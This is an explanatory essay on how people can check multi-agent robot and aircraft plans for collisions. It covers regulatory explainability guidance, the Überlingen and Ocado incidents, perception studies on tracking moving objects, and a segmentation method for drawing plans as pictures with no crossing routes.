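According to a 2026 paper published by the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA takes explainability to mean giving users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, with a level of explanation that suits the safety and operational context. Pictures of separate paths would explain a planner's output to a controller, but not its assumptions, such as the wind forecast or the time an aircraft needs to climb. A wrong assumption could easily make a plan unsafe.

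The same paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA wants the person to have a workable role, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover from a failure. This is close to Elish's concern, since a supervisor who can only press "approve" has no such role.

The proposed third issue of EASA's *Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence* extends the agency's guidance to symbolic AI, which includes rule-based reasoning, and to "advanced automation" (Level 3), where the human user may be remote or absent. If regulators eventually accept Level 3 systems, they will have to rely on evidence about the system itself instead of a person's approval of each plan.

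### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the control centre had lost several safeguards at once. One controller was handling two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had removed the visual warning of conflicts from the screens and cut the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own system and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

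About nine minutes before the collision, the Zurich controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet, the level at which the Tupolev was approaching. Anyone comparing the two predicted paths then could have found the conflict, with plenty of time to hold one aircraft at another level. In this sense, checking a joint plan could have prevented the accident.

But a person had already approved the climb. The controller was also guiding a late arrival into Friedrichshafen, and another approval step would have added to the same overloaded person's workload. A second controller at the other workstation, or a program that checked every new clearance against all other traffic, might have noticed the conflict.

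The last minute is stronger evidence against relying on human approval. With 43 seconds left, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, a safe plan for both aircraft. The Boeing's crew followed it, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided at about 35,000 feet. The BFU also blamed the international rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

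The aftermath also fits Elish's argument well. The BFU found that Skyguide's management had tolerated single staffing at night for years, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash had already killed the controller in 2004.

### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

Ocado, a British online grocer, runs a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots travel on top of a large grid and lift crates of groceries from the stacks below. On 16 July 2021, about 100 firefighters attended a fire there. Ocado said three days later that a collision between three robots had caused the fire, which had damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid. A collision between robots can therefore be dangerous even in a warehouse that stores ordinary groceries.

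Ocado's statement did not explain why the robots collided, and whether checking the plan beforehand would have helped depends on the cause. If the software had sent two robots to the same cell, a collision checker would have caught the error. If the plan was sound but a robot lost power, slipped or missed a message, the plan would have looked safe to both a person and a software checker. It would also have looked safe if a robot had stopped in a cell that the software recorded as empty, because the picture would have shown the cell as empty too. In those cases, only safeguards during execution could have helped, such as sensors that detect a stopped robot and a rule that halts its neighbours.

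Approval by a person would have been impractical anyway, because orders arrive constantly at a grocery warehouse and the plan is never finished. Even if a faulty plan did cause the fire, a supervisor would have had to find the fault in the short time between the software's decision and the robots' next moves.

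## Why are videos, single pictures and logs poor evidence of safety when there are many agents?

Planning software can already draw all the routes on a map, play the plan as a video, or print a log of each agent's position at every step. If a supervisor could confirm from any of these that no agents collide, nobody would need a special explanation.

A small example shows how much work each format leaves to the supervisor. Four agents move on a grid for six steps, and each entry in the plan gives an agent's row and column.

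| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2,1 | 2,2 | 2,3 | 2,4 | 2,5 | 3,5 | 4,5 |
| Agent B | 5,3 | 4,3 | 4,3 | 3,3 | 2,3 | 1,3 | 1,4 |
| Agent C | 6,5 | 5,5 | 4,5 | 4,5 | 3,5 | 2,5 | 1,5 |
| Agent D | 3,1 | 3,2 | 3,3 | 3,4 | 4,4 | 5,4 | 5,5 |

This plan is unsafe because A and C swap places between steps 4 and 5. A moves down column 5 from row 2 to row 3 while C moves up from row 3 to row 2. Reading down each column doesn't reveal the swap.

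### One picture of all the routes

A single picture shows each route as a line, and the supervisor looks for places where lines meet. In this plan, four of the six pairs of routes meet. A's route crosses B's at cell 2,3, B's crosses D's at 3,3, C's crosses D's at 5,5, and A's and C's share three cells of column 5. Only one of these pairs collides. A and B don't, because B reaches their crossing two steps after A was there.

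The picture also looks the same whether or not A and C collide. If A waits at cell 2,4 for two extra steps, until C has gone past, the plan becomes safe, but the drawing doesn't change because waiting adds nothing to a line. Almagor and Lahijanian illustrate the problem with a 23-step plan for three agents on a 10 by 10 grid, where the full routes cross even though the agents never collide.

The number of crossings grows quickly on a busy floor. If 15 eastbound robots and 15 northbound robots cross a warehouse, each eastbound route crosses every northbound one, making 225 crossings. The planner could print the two arrival times beside each crossing. Comparing 225 pairs of times is much less work than comparing every pair of positions at every step, but the labels would soon cover the map. Labels also work badly where robots share an aisle, as A and C do, because their lines overlap and the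 supervisor needs the times for the whole shared stretch.

A single picture can prove a plan safe if no two routes in it touch, because the agents then cannot collide, whatever their timing. But efficient plans usually have routes that touch. Almagor and Lahijanian list 24 benchmark cases with two to eight agents, and in every case the shortest plan has routes that touch.

### Following many objects in a video

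A video shows the timing that the picture leaves out, so the viewer can see A leave cell 2,3 before B arrives. But any pair of agents might collide at any moment, so the viewer has to watch the whole floor at once. Almagor and Lahijanian write that people would find it difficult to verify a plan this way unless they played the video very slowly, though they did not test this on anyone.

A video that shows one frame per step and draws every agent as the same grey dot would hide the collision between A and C. The frames before and after the swap would both show one dot in cell 2,5 and one in cell 3,5, as if both agents had waited. Numbering the dots would reveal the swap, and so would showing smooth movement between frames, because the two dots would briefly pass through each other.

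Even with a good drawing, people can follow only a few moving objects. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical crosses on a screen. One to five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen and press a key if a target briefly turned into a square. Overall they missed 9.3 per cent of these changes. With five targets they responded correctly 85.6 per cent of the time, and individual error rates ranged from 6 to 28 per cent.

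That is good performance on a difficult task, but a supervisor's task would be harder. The program that generated the motion kept the crosses at least 0.75 degrees of visual angle apart, because viewers could lose track of which was which if they collided. The experiment therefore left out the close encounters that a supervisor most needs to judge. The students also had to follow at most five crosses, which they had just been shown, while a supervisor checking a plan for 30 robots would have to follow all 30.

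### Does slowing the video down help?

People can follow far fewer objects when the objects move quickly. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, showed people 16 moving circles and asked them to find the highest speed at which they could follow a given number of the circles for about five seconds. In the results from 12 people, they identified targets correctly about 94 per cent of the time at their chosen speeds, so they had judged their own limits well. The highest speed they could manage was 30 per cent lower with two targets than with one. They could follow up to eight circles at the slowest speeds, but only one at the fastest.

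The speed limit fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of targets, and reached zero at about eight. If v(1) is the limit for one object, the limit for n objects on such a line is:

v(n) = v(1) × (1 − log n / log 8)

The formula gives a drop of 33 per cent for two objects, close to the measured 30 per cent. For four objects, the limit is a third of v(1).

A viewer who can barely follow one robot at normal speed would therefore need to play the video at a third of that speed to follow four. Four robots make six pairs and 30 make 435, so the viewer would need at least 73 viewings to cover every pair. For a one-minute plan, this would take more than three and a half hours. Slowing the video further would allow slightly larger groups, but no speed would let the viewer follow all 30 robots at once.

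Psychologists disagree about whether speed itself causes the limit. *Tracking Multiple Objects Is Limited Only by Object Spacing* attributes the limit to crowding. In its two experiments, large changes in speed and tracking time made no difference as long as the distances between objects stayed the same. On this view, fast objects are hard to follow mainly because they come close to other objects more often. But *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources* reports that even when objects were always far apart, people could follow two targets only at a much lower speed than one. This suggests that following each object uses some of a limited supply of attention.

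Which theory is right affects how much slowing a video down would help people check it. Playing the same plan at half speed doesn't change the distances between robots, so if crowding is the main problem, a slow video should be nearly as hard to follow as a fast one. If attention is the problem, slowing the video does help, but checking it takes longer. Under either theory, people would be worst at following robots when many of them converge on one doorway.

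### Noticing a collision without following anyone

A supervisor checking only for collisions doesn't need to remember which robot is which, and can just look for two robots touching. The supervisor could watch one part of the floor at a time and replay the video for the next part, so fewer than the calculated 73 viewings may be enough.

*Multiple event monitoring* (Wu and Wolfe, 2016) tested something closer to this. In one of its six experiments, 12 people watched identical circles move around a screen. Two, four, six or eight of the circles each carried a small black "bag", and an equal number carried nothing. At some point, one circle passed its bag to a circle without one while the two overlapped. Viewers had two seconds to press a key and then had to mark both circles.

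Wu and Wolfe assumed that a person monitors K items out of N and notices the event only if it happens to one of those K. The proportion of events that people catch is then:

P = K / N

They estimated K at about 2.6 for this task, and at 2.8 when two circles exchanged bags. Replacing the circles with distinct cartoon animals carrying apples didn't improve performance. People could follow more than five animals when they didn't also have to look for events. With K = 2.6 and eight carriers, the formula predicts that people catch about a third of the events.

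Some features of this task made it harder than checking a plan. The circles constantly crossed each other harmlessly, and viewers had to notice a small bag passing from one circle to another, whereas in a video of a plan any overlap is an error. Viewers may also have a useful strategy for spotting events between two objects. Each extra carrier slowed their responses by only about 16 milliseconds, and Wu and Wolfe suggest that people may have been watching for pairs about to touch. They also cite an experiment in which people could keep more objects from colliding than they could track.

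A supervisor's task is harder in other ways. The participants knew that an exchange would happen within a few seconds, but a supervisor may watch for several minutes without expecting to see a problem, since almost every plan will be safe.

Andersen and Kim (2001) found in *Perceptual information and attentional constraints in visual search of collision events* that people were "quite accurate" overall at detecting collisions in displays that simulated several objects moving in three-dimensional space. But people relied mainly on expansion, the way an object's image grows as it approaches. In an overhead video of a warehouse floor, the robots stay the same distance from the camera and their images don't grow, so the viewer loses that cue. Even with it, people in the study did not take in all the objects at once.

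A viewer who can replay a video has more chances to spot a collision than these laboratory tasks allowed. If the viewer misses two collisions in three on each viewing, and the viewings are independent, they would still miss (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent, after five viewings and about 2 per cent after ten. In practice the viewings are probably not independent, because a viewer who overlooked a corner once may well overlook it again. Watching the floor section by section would help, but it would make the check slower and duller.

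### Pausing the video

A supervisor can also pause the video and study a single frame instead of having to follow moving objects. Experiments with simulated radar screens give some idea of how well this works.

Palmer, Clausner and Kellman (2008), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Displays via Perceptual Cues*, showed people still images of aircraft seen from above. Each aircraft pointed in its direction of travel and had an altitude label. All aircraft flew at the same speed, and two were in conflict if they were in the same altitude band and would reach the same point if they kept going. Half of the images contained a conflict. In the first experiment, 40 students each judged 120 images with 2, 7 or 12 aircraft. They were nearly perfect with two aircraft, but became slower and less accurate as the number rose.

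The response times suggest that nobody checked every pair of aircraft before deciding that an image was safe. Two aircraft make one pair, seven make 21 and twelve make 66, so a complete check should take far longer for each aircraft added to a crowded screen. Instead, each extra aircraft added about half a second when the image contained a conflict and a little over one second when it did not. According to Palmer and colleagues, people may have searched the screen area by area.

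In the second experiment, every image showed 12 aircraft and up to three places where flight paths crossed. Of the 60 participants, 54 were students. The group that saw ordinary labels, with no other sign of altitude, was right 68.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Answers took about 12 seconds or longer on average. Participants said "no conflict" too readily, so they did better on safe images than on unsafe ones and missed more than three conflicts in ten. For a supervisor, a missed conflict is the dangerous kind of mistake. Participants were better at spotting aircraft flying straight at each other, and worse when the aircraft were still far from the point where they would meet.

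Novices might do badly at a task that professionals find easy, so it is useful that *Visual search in complex displays* (Remington et al., 2000) reports four similar experiments with air traffic controllers. The amount of traffic strongly and consistently affected how well the controllers found conflicts, as did the angle and timing of the conflict. Removing fixed routes had almost no negative effect, and controllers sometimes did better without them. Experience evidently doesn't remove the difficulty of a crowded screen, and fixed routes may help less than one would expect.

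These error rates don't carry over directly to a paused video of a robot plan. The participants had to predict where aircraft would go, while a supervisor can press play and see. Robots on a floor also have no altitude labels to read. But a paused video shows only one moment. To rule out a collision over 60 steps, the supervisor would need to examine 60 frames and check the 59 moves between them for robots swapping places. Novices needed 12 seconds for 12 aircraft and made many errors. At that pace, the frames alone would take 12 minutes.

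Video may still be adequate for a very small fleet. With four robots there are only six pairs, and a careful person could watch the plan several times at low speed. This becomes difficult with ten or thirty robots.

### Reading a log

A log contains all the information needed to check a plan, including the times. The table at the start of this section is a generous version of one, because it lines up the steps so that the reader can compare agents. Many logs list one agent's complete path and then the next agent's. In a simplified version of one such format, the entries for the collision between A and C would look like this:

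```
"agent": "A", "steps": [ ...
  {"time": 4, "cell": [2, 5]},
  {"time": 5, "cell": [3, 5]}, ...
"agent": "C", "steps": [ ...
  {"time": 4, "cell": [3, 5]},
  {"time": 5, "cell": [2, 5]}, ...
```

No single entry looks wrong, so to find the collision a reader has to notice that A's two cells are C's two cells in reverse order, at the same two times. In a plan with 60 steps and B's path listed in between, the matching entries would be about 120 entries apart. With 30 agents, the log would contain 1,800 positions. A text search wouldn't help much, because the reader doesn't know which cell to search for and most cells appear many times.

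Searching the log for the word "collision" could be even more misleading. The planner may record every collision it found and removed while planning, so the log of a safe plan can contain a long list of them. According to *maPO* (Muppasani, Dey and colleagues, 2026), logs from one advanced version of conflict-based search consist mostly of numbers and structural data, such as constraint tables and search steps. These logs describe how the planner worked, which is useful to a programmer looking for a bug but not to someone approving the plan.

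### Turning the log into sentences

Muppasani and colleagues built a system that converts these logs into ordinary language. It is built around an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things a plan involves (agents, paths, collisions, changes of route) and the relations between them. A program sorts the planner's log into these categories. A user can ask, for example, why an agent had to wait, which other agent was involved and where the two would have collided. The program then looks up the relevant entries and puts them into a sentence template. The system works with different planners, as long as their logs are in the right format.

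An online survey of 28 computer science students and faculty members then tested whether people preferred these answers to the log itself. It covered three plans with two, three and seven agents, each produced by a different planning method. For each of two questions per plan, participants saw relevant excerpts from the log beside the generated answer. They chose the clearer format and rated the clarity of the generated answer from 1 to 5, but did not rate the log.

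| Agents | Question | Chose generated text | Its mean clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | What is agent 1's final plan? | 96.4% | 4.46 |
| 2 | How did the planner resolve the conflict? | 92.9% | 4.39 |
| 3 | What is the summary of the whole plan? | 85.7% | 4.04 |
| 3 | How and why did agent 1's plan change? | 100% | 4.36 |
| 7 | Why did agent 5 take an inefficient path? | 96.4% | 4.54 |
| 7 | Why did agent 3 have a long wait? | 100% | 4.61 |

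Participants chose the generated text in 159 of 167 recorded choices (95.2 per cent) and gave it an average clarity score of 4.40. The preference was statistically significant for every question. *OMEGA* (Muppasani, Dey and colleagues, 2026), which presents the system as an interactive tool, gives slightly different figures of 94 per cent and 4.44.

This is good evidence that people find raw logs unpleasant to read, even when they have technical training and someone has already picked out the relevant lines. It doesn't show that the text helps them recognise an unsafe plan, because none of the six questions was about whether any agents would collide, and the survey did not measure how many people caught a planted collision in either format. People can find a sentence clear without knowing that it is false. The summary of the whole plan, which is probably closest to what a supervisor would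 want, got the lowest scores.

Muppasani and colleagues also applied three standard readability formulas to 18 generated answers about a plan for 20 agents on an 11 by 11 grid. The answers scored as very easy to read. These formulas measure things like word and sentence length, so "No agents collide" would get the same score even if two agents in the plan did collide.

The text depends on what the planner recorded, so better writing can't solve this problem. If the planner doesn't detect the swap between A and C, the swap will be missing from its list of collisions and from any answer based on that list. The supervisor would have to go back to the coordinates to find the mistake. The system can also produce a series of pictures in which no paths cross, but the survey didn't compare these with the text or the log.

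### Highlighting near misses

Video is easier to review if software marks the moments that deserve attention, because the supervisor then doesn't have to watch the whole floor. A program could turn any two robots red whenever they come within a metre of each other and let the supervisor jump between these moments. If a plan has 40 near misses and each takes five seconds to watch, the supervisor could review them all in less than four minutes.

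Drawing attention to the right places helps. In the second experiment by Palmer and colleagues, another group saw higher aircraft drawn larger and darker, so they could compare altitudes without reading the labels. They were faster than the group without these cues and more accurate, at 78.5 per cent against 68.5. Controllers in the study by Remington et al. also found conflicts faster when colour showed altitude. But these cues only made existing information easier to see. Viewers still had to find the conflicts themselves, and the students who had the cues got more than a fifth of the images wrong.

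Highlighting near misses goes further, because the program selects what the viewer needs to look at. The supervisor can judge whether the gap between each highlighted pair is wide enough. But a plan is safe only if no robots collide anywhere else, and the supervisor has to trust the program for that. If the program misses the swap between A and C, nothing turns red, and a supervisor who checks only the highlights won't see it.

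The *OMEGA* tool animates the agents and highlights conflicts, but it takes those conflicts from a list in the planner's log. A supervisor who relies on the highlights must therefore trust the planner, which the check was meant to avoid. A separate program that calculates distances directly from the paths would be much better, but the evidence of safety would then come from the program's independent collision check, not from the person watching the video.

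The distance that triggers a highlight is also hard to choose. Robots in a busy warehouse often follow each other down the aisles, so a limit of two metres might turn half the fleet red. A limit of ten centimetres would highlight few robots, but it would miss passes that are too tight for a wet floor or an unsteady load. If the program reports that two forklifts will pass 20 centimetres apart, a supervisor who knows their loads can decide whether that is enough.

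## How can a plan be drawn so that a person can see that nothing collides?

The routes in an efficient plan usually touch, so one picture is rarely enough. Almagor and Lahijanian split the plan into consecutive periods and draw a picture of each, so that no routes touch within a picture. Their 23-step plan for three agents becomes three pictures, covering steps 1 to 9, 10 to 16 and 17 to 23.

In each picture, two agents' lines touch if both agents visit the same cell, even at different steps. Having no lines touch within a picture is therefore a stricter test than safety requires, but a person can check it by looking.

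### Segments and the index

Number the steps of a plan from 1 to T. A division of the plan into r segments is a list of times

1 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tᵣ = T + 1

in which segment i runs from step tᵢ₋₁ to step tᵢ − 1. For each segment, list the cells that each agent visits. The division is valid if no cell appears in the lists of two different agents for the same segment. The index of the plan is the smallest r for which a valid division exists.

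For example, robot A drives down column 2 of a small grid and stops, while robot B waits beside the column and then crosses it.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1,2 | 2,2 | 3,2 | 3,2 | 3,2 |
| Robot B | 2,1 | 2,1 | 2,1 | 2,2 | 2,3 |

The plan needs two pictures because both robots use cell 2,2. Up to time 3, A has visited three cells and B has only been in cell 2,1, so their lines don't touch. At time 4, B enters cell 2,2, where A was at time 2, so the program cuts the plan after time 3. In the second picture, A is a dot in cell 3,2 and B is a line from 2,2 to 2,3. These don't touch either, so the index is 2.

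A has to stay in the second picture even though it has stopped, since B could still run into it. Pictures for a warehouse therefore need to follow the rule that agents stay parked at their goals, not the rule that they disappear when they reach them.

### Why cutting as late as possible gives the fewest pictures

The method is greedy, meaning that it makes each segment as long as it can without looking ahead. On a grid, the program keeps a table of which agents have visited which cells in the current segment. At each step it looks up every agent's cell. If another agent has already been there, the program ends the segment one step earlier, empties the table and starts again from the agents' current positions. This takes little more computation than using a table to check the plan for shared cells.

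It isn't obvious that this gives the fewest pictures, because a long first segment might conceivably leave an awkward remainder. Almagor and Lahijanian proved that it never does. Take any other valid division of the same plan. Let gᵢ be the last step in the greedy method's picture i, and hᵢ the last step in the other division's picture i. The proof shows that hᵢ ≤ gᵢ for every i, so the greedy method never falls behind:

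- Both divisions start at step 1, and the greedy method extends its first picture as far as possible. Hence h₁ ≤ g₁.
- Suppose hᵢ ≤ gᵢ. The other division's next picture runs from hᵢ + 1 to hᵢ₊₁ with no lines touching. The greedy method starts its next picture at gᵢ + 1, which is the same step or a later one. Everything from there to hᵢ₊₁ lies inside the other division's picture, and leaving out the early part of a picture can't make lines touch. The greedy picture can therefore reach at least hᵢ₊₁.

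When the other division reaches the end of the plan, the greedy method must have reached it too, with no more pictures.

This result applies to a plan that already exists. A different plan for the same agents might need fewer pictures, but finding one is a much harder problem, and its routes may be longer.

### Soundness, completeness and simplicity

Almagor and Lahijanian judge any scheme for explaining an answer by three properties. In the case of collision-free plans, they come to this:

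- Soundness: if an explanation exists, the plan is free of collisions.
- Completeness: if the plan is free of collisions, an explanation exists.
- Simplicity: an explanation is easy to find and easy to check.

They give no formal definition of simplicity, because it depends on who does the checking.

With no limit on the number of pictures, their scheme can explain any collision-free plan, if necessary with one picture of dots per step. But 60 pictures of dots are little better than a slow video. A limit of five pictures makes the explanations simpler but leaves many safe plans without one. In their benchmark cases with two to eight agents, the shortest plans needed two to four pictures, so all of them would meet this limit. In the tests by Kottinger and colleagues with 30 agents on a 33 by 33 grid, plans from standard conflict-based search needed about 24 pictures on average, so a limit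 of five would presumably rule out most of them.

The number of pictures is also a rough measure of how simple an explanation is for a person, because it ignores what each picture looks like. Almagor and colleagues use it to measure the simplicity of a plan, but thirty long routes that wind around each other a millimetre apart have an index of 1, just like two straight lines on opposite sides of the floor. The pictures can also cover very different amounts of the plan. In an example with nine agents, Kottinger and colleagues remark that many segments cover only tiny parts of it. The supervisor then has to look at a series of nearly identical pictures in which most robots have barely moved.

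### Moves that fall between two pictures

In the two-robot example, the first picture ends with B in cell 2,1 and the second begins with B in cell 2,2. Neither picture shows the move between these cells. That move was harmless, but leaving out a move in this way can hide a collision.

The unsafe plan for four agents in the previous section shows how. In that plan, A and C swap places between steps 4 and 5. The greedy method divides it into three pictures:

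| Picture | Steps | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 | 2,1 → 2,2 → 2,3 | 5,3 → 4,3 | 6,5 → 5,5 → 4,5 | 3,1 → 3,2 → 3,3 |
| 2 | 3–4 | 2,4 → 2,5 | 3,3 → 2,3 | 4,5 → 3,5 | 3,4 → 4,4 |
| 3 | 5–6 | 3,5 → 4,5 | 1,3 → 1,4 | 2,5 → 1,5 | 5,4 → 5,5 |

No lines touch in any picture, so a supervisor who checks each one would approve a head-on collision between A and C. The collision can be found only by comparing the end of picture 2 with the start of picture 3, between which A moves from cell 2,5 to cell 3,5 and C moves from cell 3,5 to cell 2,5.

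When two agents swap places, each enters the cell the other has just left, so the steps before and after the swap can never belong to the same segment. The plan must therefore be cut at every swap, and no segment shows the swap itself.

The scheme is still formally sound. Almagor and Lahijanian define a plan as a set of paths that don't collide, and they count swaps as collisions, so a plan with a swap should never reach the drawing stage. But software has to rule out swaps beforehand, and the supervisor has to trust it because the pictures don't show whether a swap occurs.

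The gap closes if consecutive pictures share a time step, so that one covers steps 0 to 3 and the next covers steps 3 to 6. Every move then appears in some picture, and a swap would show up as two lines on top of each other. In the two-robot example, the second picture would start at time 3 and include B's move out of cell 2,1, and the index would still be 2.

The published work is inconsistent about whether consecutive segments share a time step. The 2020 paper defines each segment as ending one step before the next starts, but its proof for the greedy method has them share a step. The 2022 paper keeps them separate. *Explainable Multi-Robot Motion Planning via Segmentation*, by Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, labels the pictures of one grid plan 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8, with shared ends.

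When pictures share steps, no picture can include an agent entering a cell just as another leaves it, because both agents would have that cell in their lists for that picture. No set of pictures with shared steps can therefore explain the safe version of the four-agent plan, in which A waits two extra steps for C to go past, even though that plan has no collision under the usual grid rules. A enters cell 2,5 in the same step that C leaves it, and B enters cell 3,3 in the same step that D leaves it.

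One remedy is to forbid such moves, as some planners already do. If A and B each wait one step longer, the last agent arrives at step 9 instead of step 8, and the plan divides into steps 0 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 to 9. The extra wait may also prevent a physical collision. Without it, A drives into cell 2,5 from the side while C drives out at the top, and if both move at the same steady speed, their centres come within about 0.71 of a cell's width of each other. Round robots wider than that would collide, even though the grid rules count the move as safe.

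Another remedy is to end each picture in the middle of a move. If the pictures change at steps 2½ and 5½, the first ends with D halfway out of cell 3,3 and B halfway towards it, and their lines don't touch. The safe plan then needs no extra waiting, and a swap would still be visible because the two robots would meet at the midpoint. But when one robot follows directly behind another down an aisle, even a one-step picture shows both visiting the same place, so each picture would have to cover less than one step.

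### Continuous time and wide robots

Cuts between steps come naturally in multi-robot motion planning, where time is continuous. In *MAPS-X*, Kottinger and colleagues define two robots' trajectories as disjoint over an interval from t₁ to t₂ if

pᵢ(t) ≠ pⱼ(t′) for all t and t′ in [t₁, t₂]

where pᵢ(t) is the position of robot i on the floor at time t. Setting t = t′ would give the ordinary condition for avoiding a collision. Consecutive intervals share their endpoints, so no movement is missing from the pictures. One of the group's plans for three robots, for instance, has pictures for 0 to 8.31 seconds, 8.31 to 17.1 seconds and 17.1 to 22.4 seconds.

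The greedy method still works, but it has limitations. It gives the fewest pictures only among divisions whose cuts fall on multiples of a chosen interval Δt, the only moments the program considers. If the program looks for intersections by joining sampled positions with straight lines, it could miss a brief touch where a robot's real path curves outwards between two samples. The program also has to compare each new piece of the routes with everything drawn so far in the segment, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the plan's length.

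The definition treats each robot as a point, so two wide robots could have separate lines in the picture and still hit each other. *MAPS-X* mentions that the definition extends easily to robots with two-dimensional shapes, and mathematically it does. The program draws the band of floor that each robot's body covers, with a safety margin if needed, and starts a new picture when two bands would touch.

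Almagor and Lahijanian connect the grid to real robots differently. They divide the floor into regions and design a controller for each move between neighbouring regions that keeps the robot within those two regions. Every move takes the same time, long enough for the slowest one, so the robots stay in step. If the robots use separate regions during a segment, their trajectories are also separate. This guarantee covers only the trajectories, so the regions must also be large enough that a robot's body doesn't stick out into the next one.

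Bands make the pictures more accurate but also require more of them, especially when robots follow each other. Suppose two robots drive down an aisle at 1 metre per second, with half a metre between them. After half a second, the front of the second robot reaches the place where the back of the first was when the picture began, so the program has to start a new picture. At that rate, 30 seconds of driving takes 60 pictures.

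Bands work no better for aircraft, because they have to include the separation minimum. To show that two aircraft at the same level stay 5 nautical miles apart, a picture needs a band 5 miles wide along each path, 2.5 miles on either side. Two airliners flying 10 miles apart on the same route at 480 knots are legally separated, and each covers 8 miles a minute. The rear aircraft's band reaches the start of the other's band after 5 miles, or about 38 seconds, so an hour of this ordinary traffic would take 96 pictures. A controller would learn more from the distance between the two aircraft.

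A large floor is also hard to check on a screen. On a screen half a metre wide, a warehouse floor 100 metres across appears at 1:200, so a 20-centimetre gap between two robots is one millimetre wide. The supervisor would need to zoom in to see that the bands are separate, and would then no longer see the whole floor.

### Adding height

The paths of two aircraft can cross on a map even when the aircraft are thousands of feet apart in altitude. Almagor and Lahijanian designed their scheme for two dimensions, but they suggest two ways to extend it to three.

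The simpler option is to divide the airspace into layers and draw each layer as a separate map. They consider this reasonable for air traffic control, which already divides airspace this way. It works well for aircraft in level flight, but an aircraft climbing from 31,000 to 35,000 feet would appear on several maps in turn, and the controller would have to check it on each one. The boundaries between layers also create the same problem as the cuts between pictures. If a boundary lies at 33,000 feet, aircraft at 32,900 and 33,100 feet are on different maps, although they may be only 200 feet apart. Overlapping the layers by at least the minimum vertical separation would fix this, but some aircraft would then appear twice. Every segment also needs a map for each layer, so four segments and six layers make 24 maps.

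Drones change height too freely for layers to be practical, so Almagor and Lahijanian propose choosing a viewpoint for each segment from which no paths appear to cross. If two paths met in space, they would also meet in the picture from any angle, so a picture with no crossings shows that no paths meet. In a picture drawn without perspective, two points also never look further apart than they are, so the real gap between two paths is at least as large as it looks.

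There isn't always a viewpoint from which the paths appear separate. If two drones fly closed loops that pass through each other like links in a chain, their paths appear to cross from every side, and the program would also have to split the plan into time segments. Almagor and Lahijanian left computing viewpoints to future work. Changing the angle from one picture to the next may also confuse the supervisor, who has to work out again which way is up and which drone is which. For aircraft, an oblique view also mixes horizontal and vertical distances, while the rules set a separate minimum for each.

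### How quickly do people see that lines cross?

The scheme depends on the assumption that people can easily tell whether any lines in a picture touch. Almagor and Lahijanian write that people can verify this very quickly because the brain identifies line intersections in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The group's three later papers on the scheme, published up to 2023, repeat the claim. None of the four papers tests it on people looking at plans.

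The papers cite two studies of animals' brains. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and found that they respond to light in a small part of the visual field, often only to bars or edges at a particular angle. Tang and colleagues (2018) imaged large numbers of neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques and found many that respond selectively to more complex patterns. The macaque study supports the claim better, since a crossing is one such pattern. But neither study tested whether animals or people can tell if a drawing full of lines contains a crossing. According to *Hiding the Rabbit*, a study of how people search for shapes, the primary visual cortex handles lines and orientations, and later areas combine these into longer contours. A neuron's early response to one small patch doesn't mean that a person can quickly judge the whole picture.

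Experiments on visual search come closer to the supervisor's task. Psychologists ask people to find a target among other items and measure how the response time changes as they add items. If the time hardly changes, as with a red dot among blue ones, the target "pops out" and the visual system presumably checks the whole display at once. If each extra item adds time, people have to search.

Wolfe and DiMase (2003), in *Do Intersections Serve as Basic Features in Visual Search?*, found that search for the presence or absence of intersections was "very inefficient", and concluded that an intersection should not count as a basic feature that guides the eye. Crossings had seemed to pop out in some early experiments, where people looked for a plus sign among L shapes. But a plus sign and an L also differ in apparent size and number of line ends, so Wolfe and DiMase ran two sets of experiments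 designed to control for these differences.

Other evidence, however, suggests that the visual system detects some crossings directly. In *A visual search asymmetry for plaids*, Solomon, Morgan and Chubb (2025) showed participants displays of 18 or 72 small, blurred patches of stripes. Some patches had stripes in one direction, and others, called plaids, had two sets of stripes crossing at right angles. Participants reported whether the odd one out was on the left or the right. When they looked for a plaid among one-direction patches with equally fine stripes, each extra patch added less than 5 milliseconds on average. Looking for a one-direction patch among plaids took longer. These results suggest that it is easier to find a crossing among plain lines, as a supervisor needs to do, than to find plain lines among crossings.

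The experiment had only four participants, all of whom worked in vision research, including one author. The plaids were isolated patches that crossed at right angles, whereas routes on a map are long and can meet at any angle. Two routes on a grid can also touch without forming a cross. One can end at the side of the other in a T shape, or both can run along the same aisle, where the lines merge and look like a single route. Even a perfect detector of crossings would miss the merged lines, and a supervisor might notice them only because of a change of colour.

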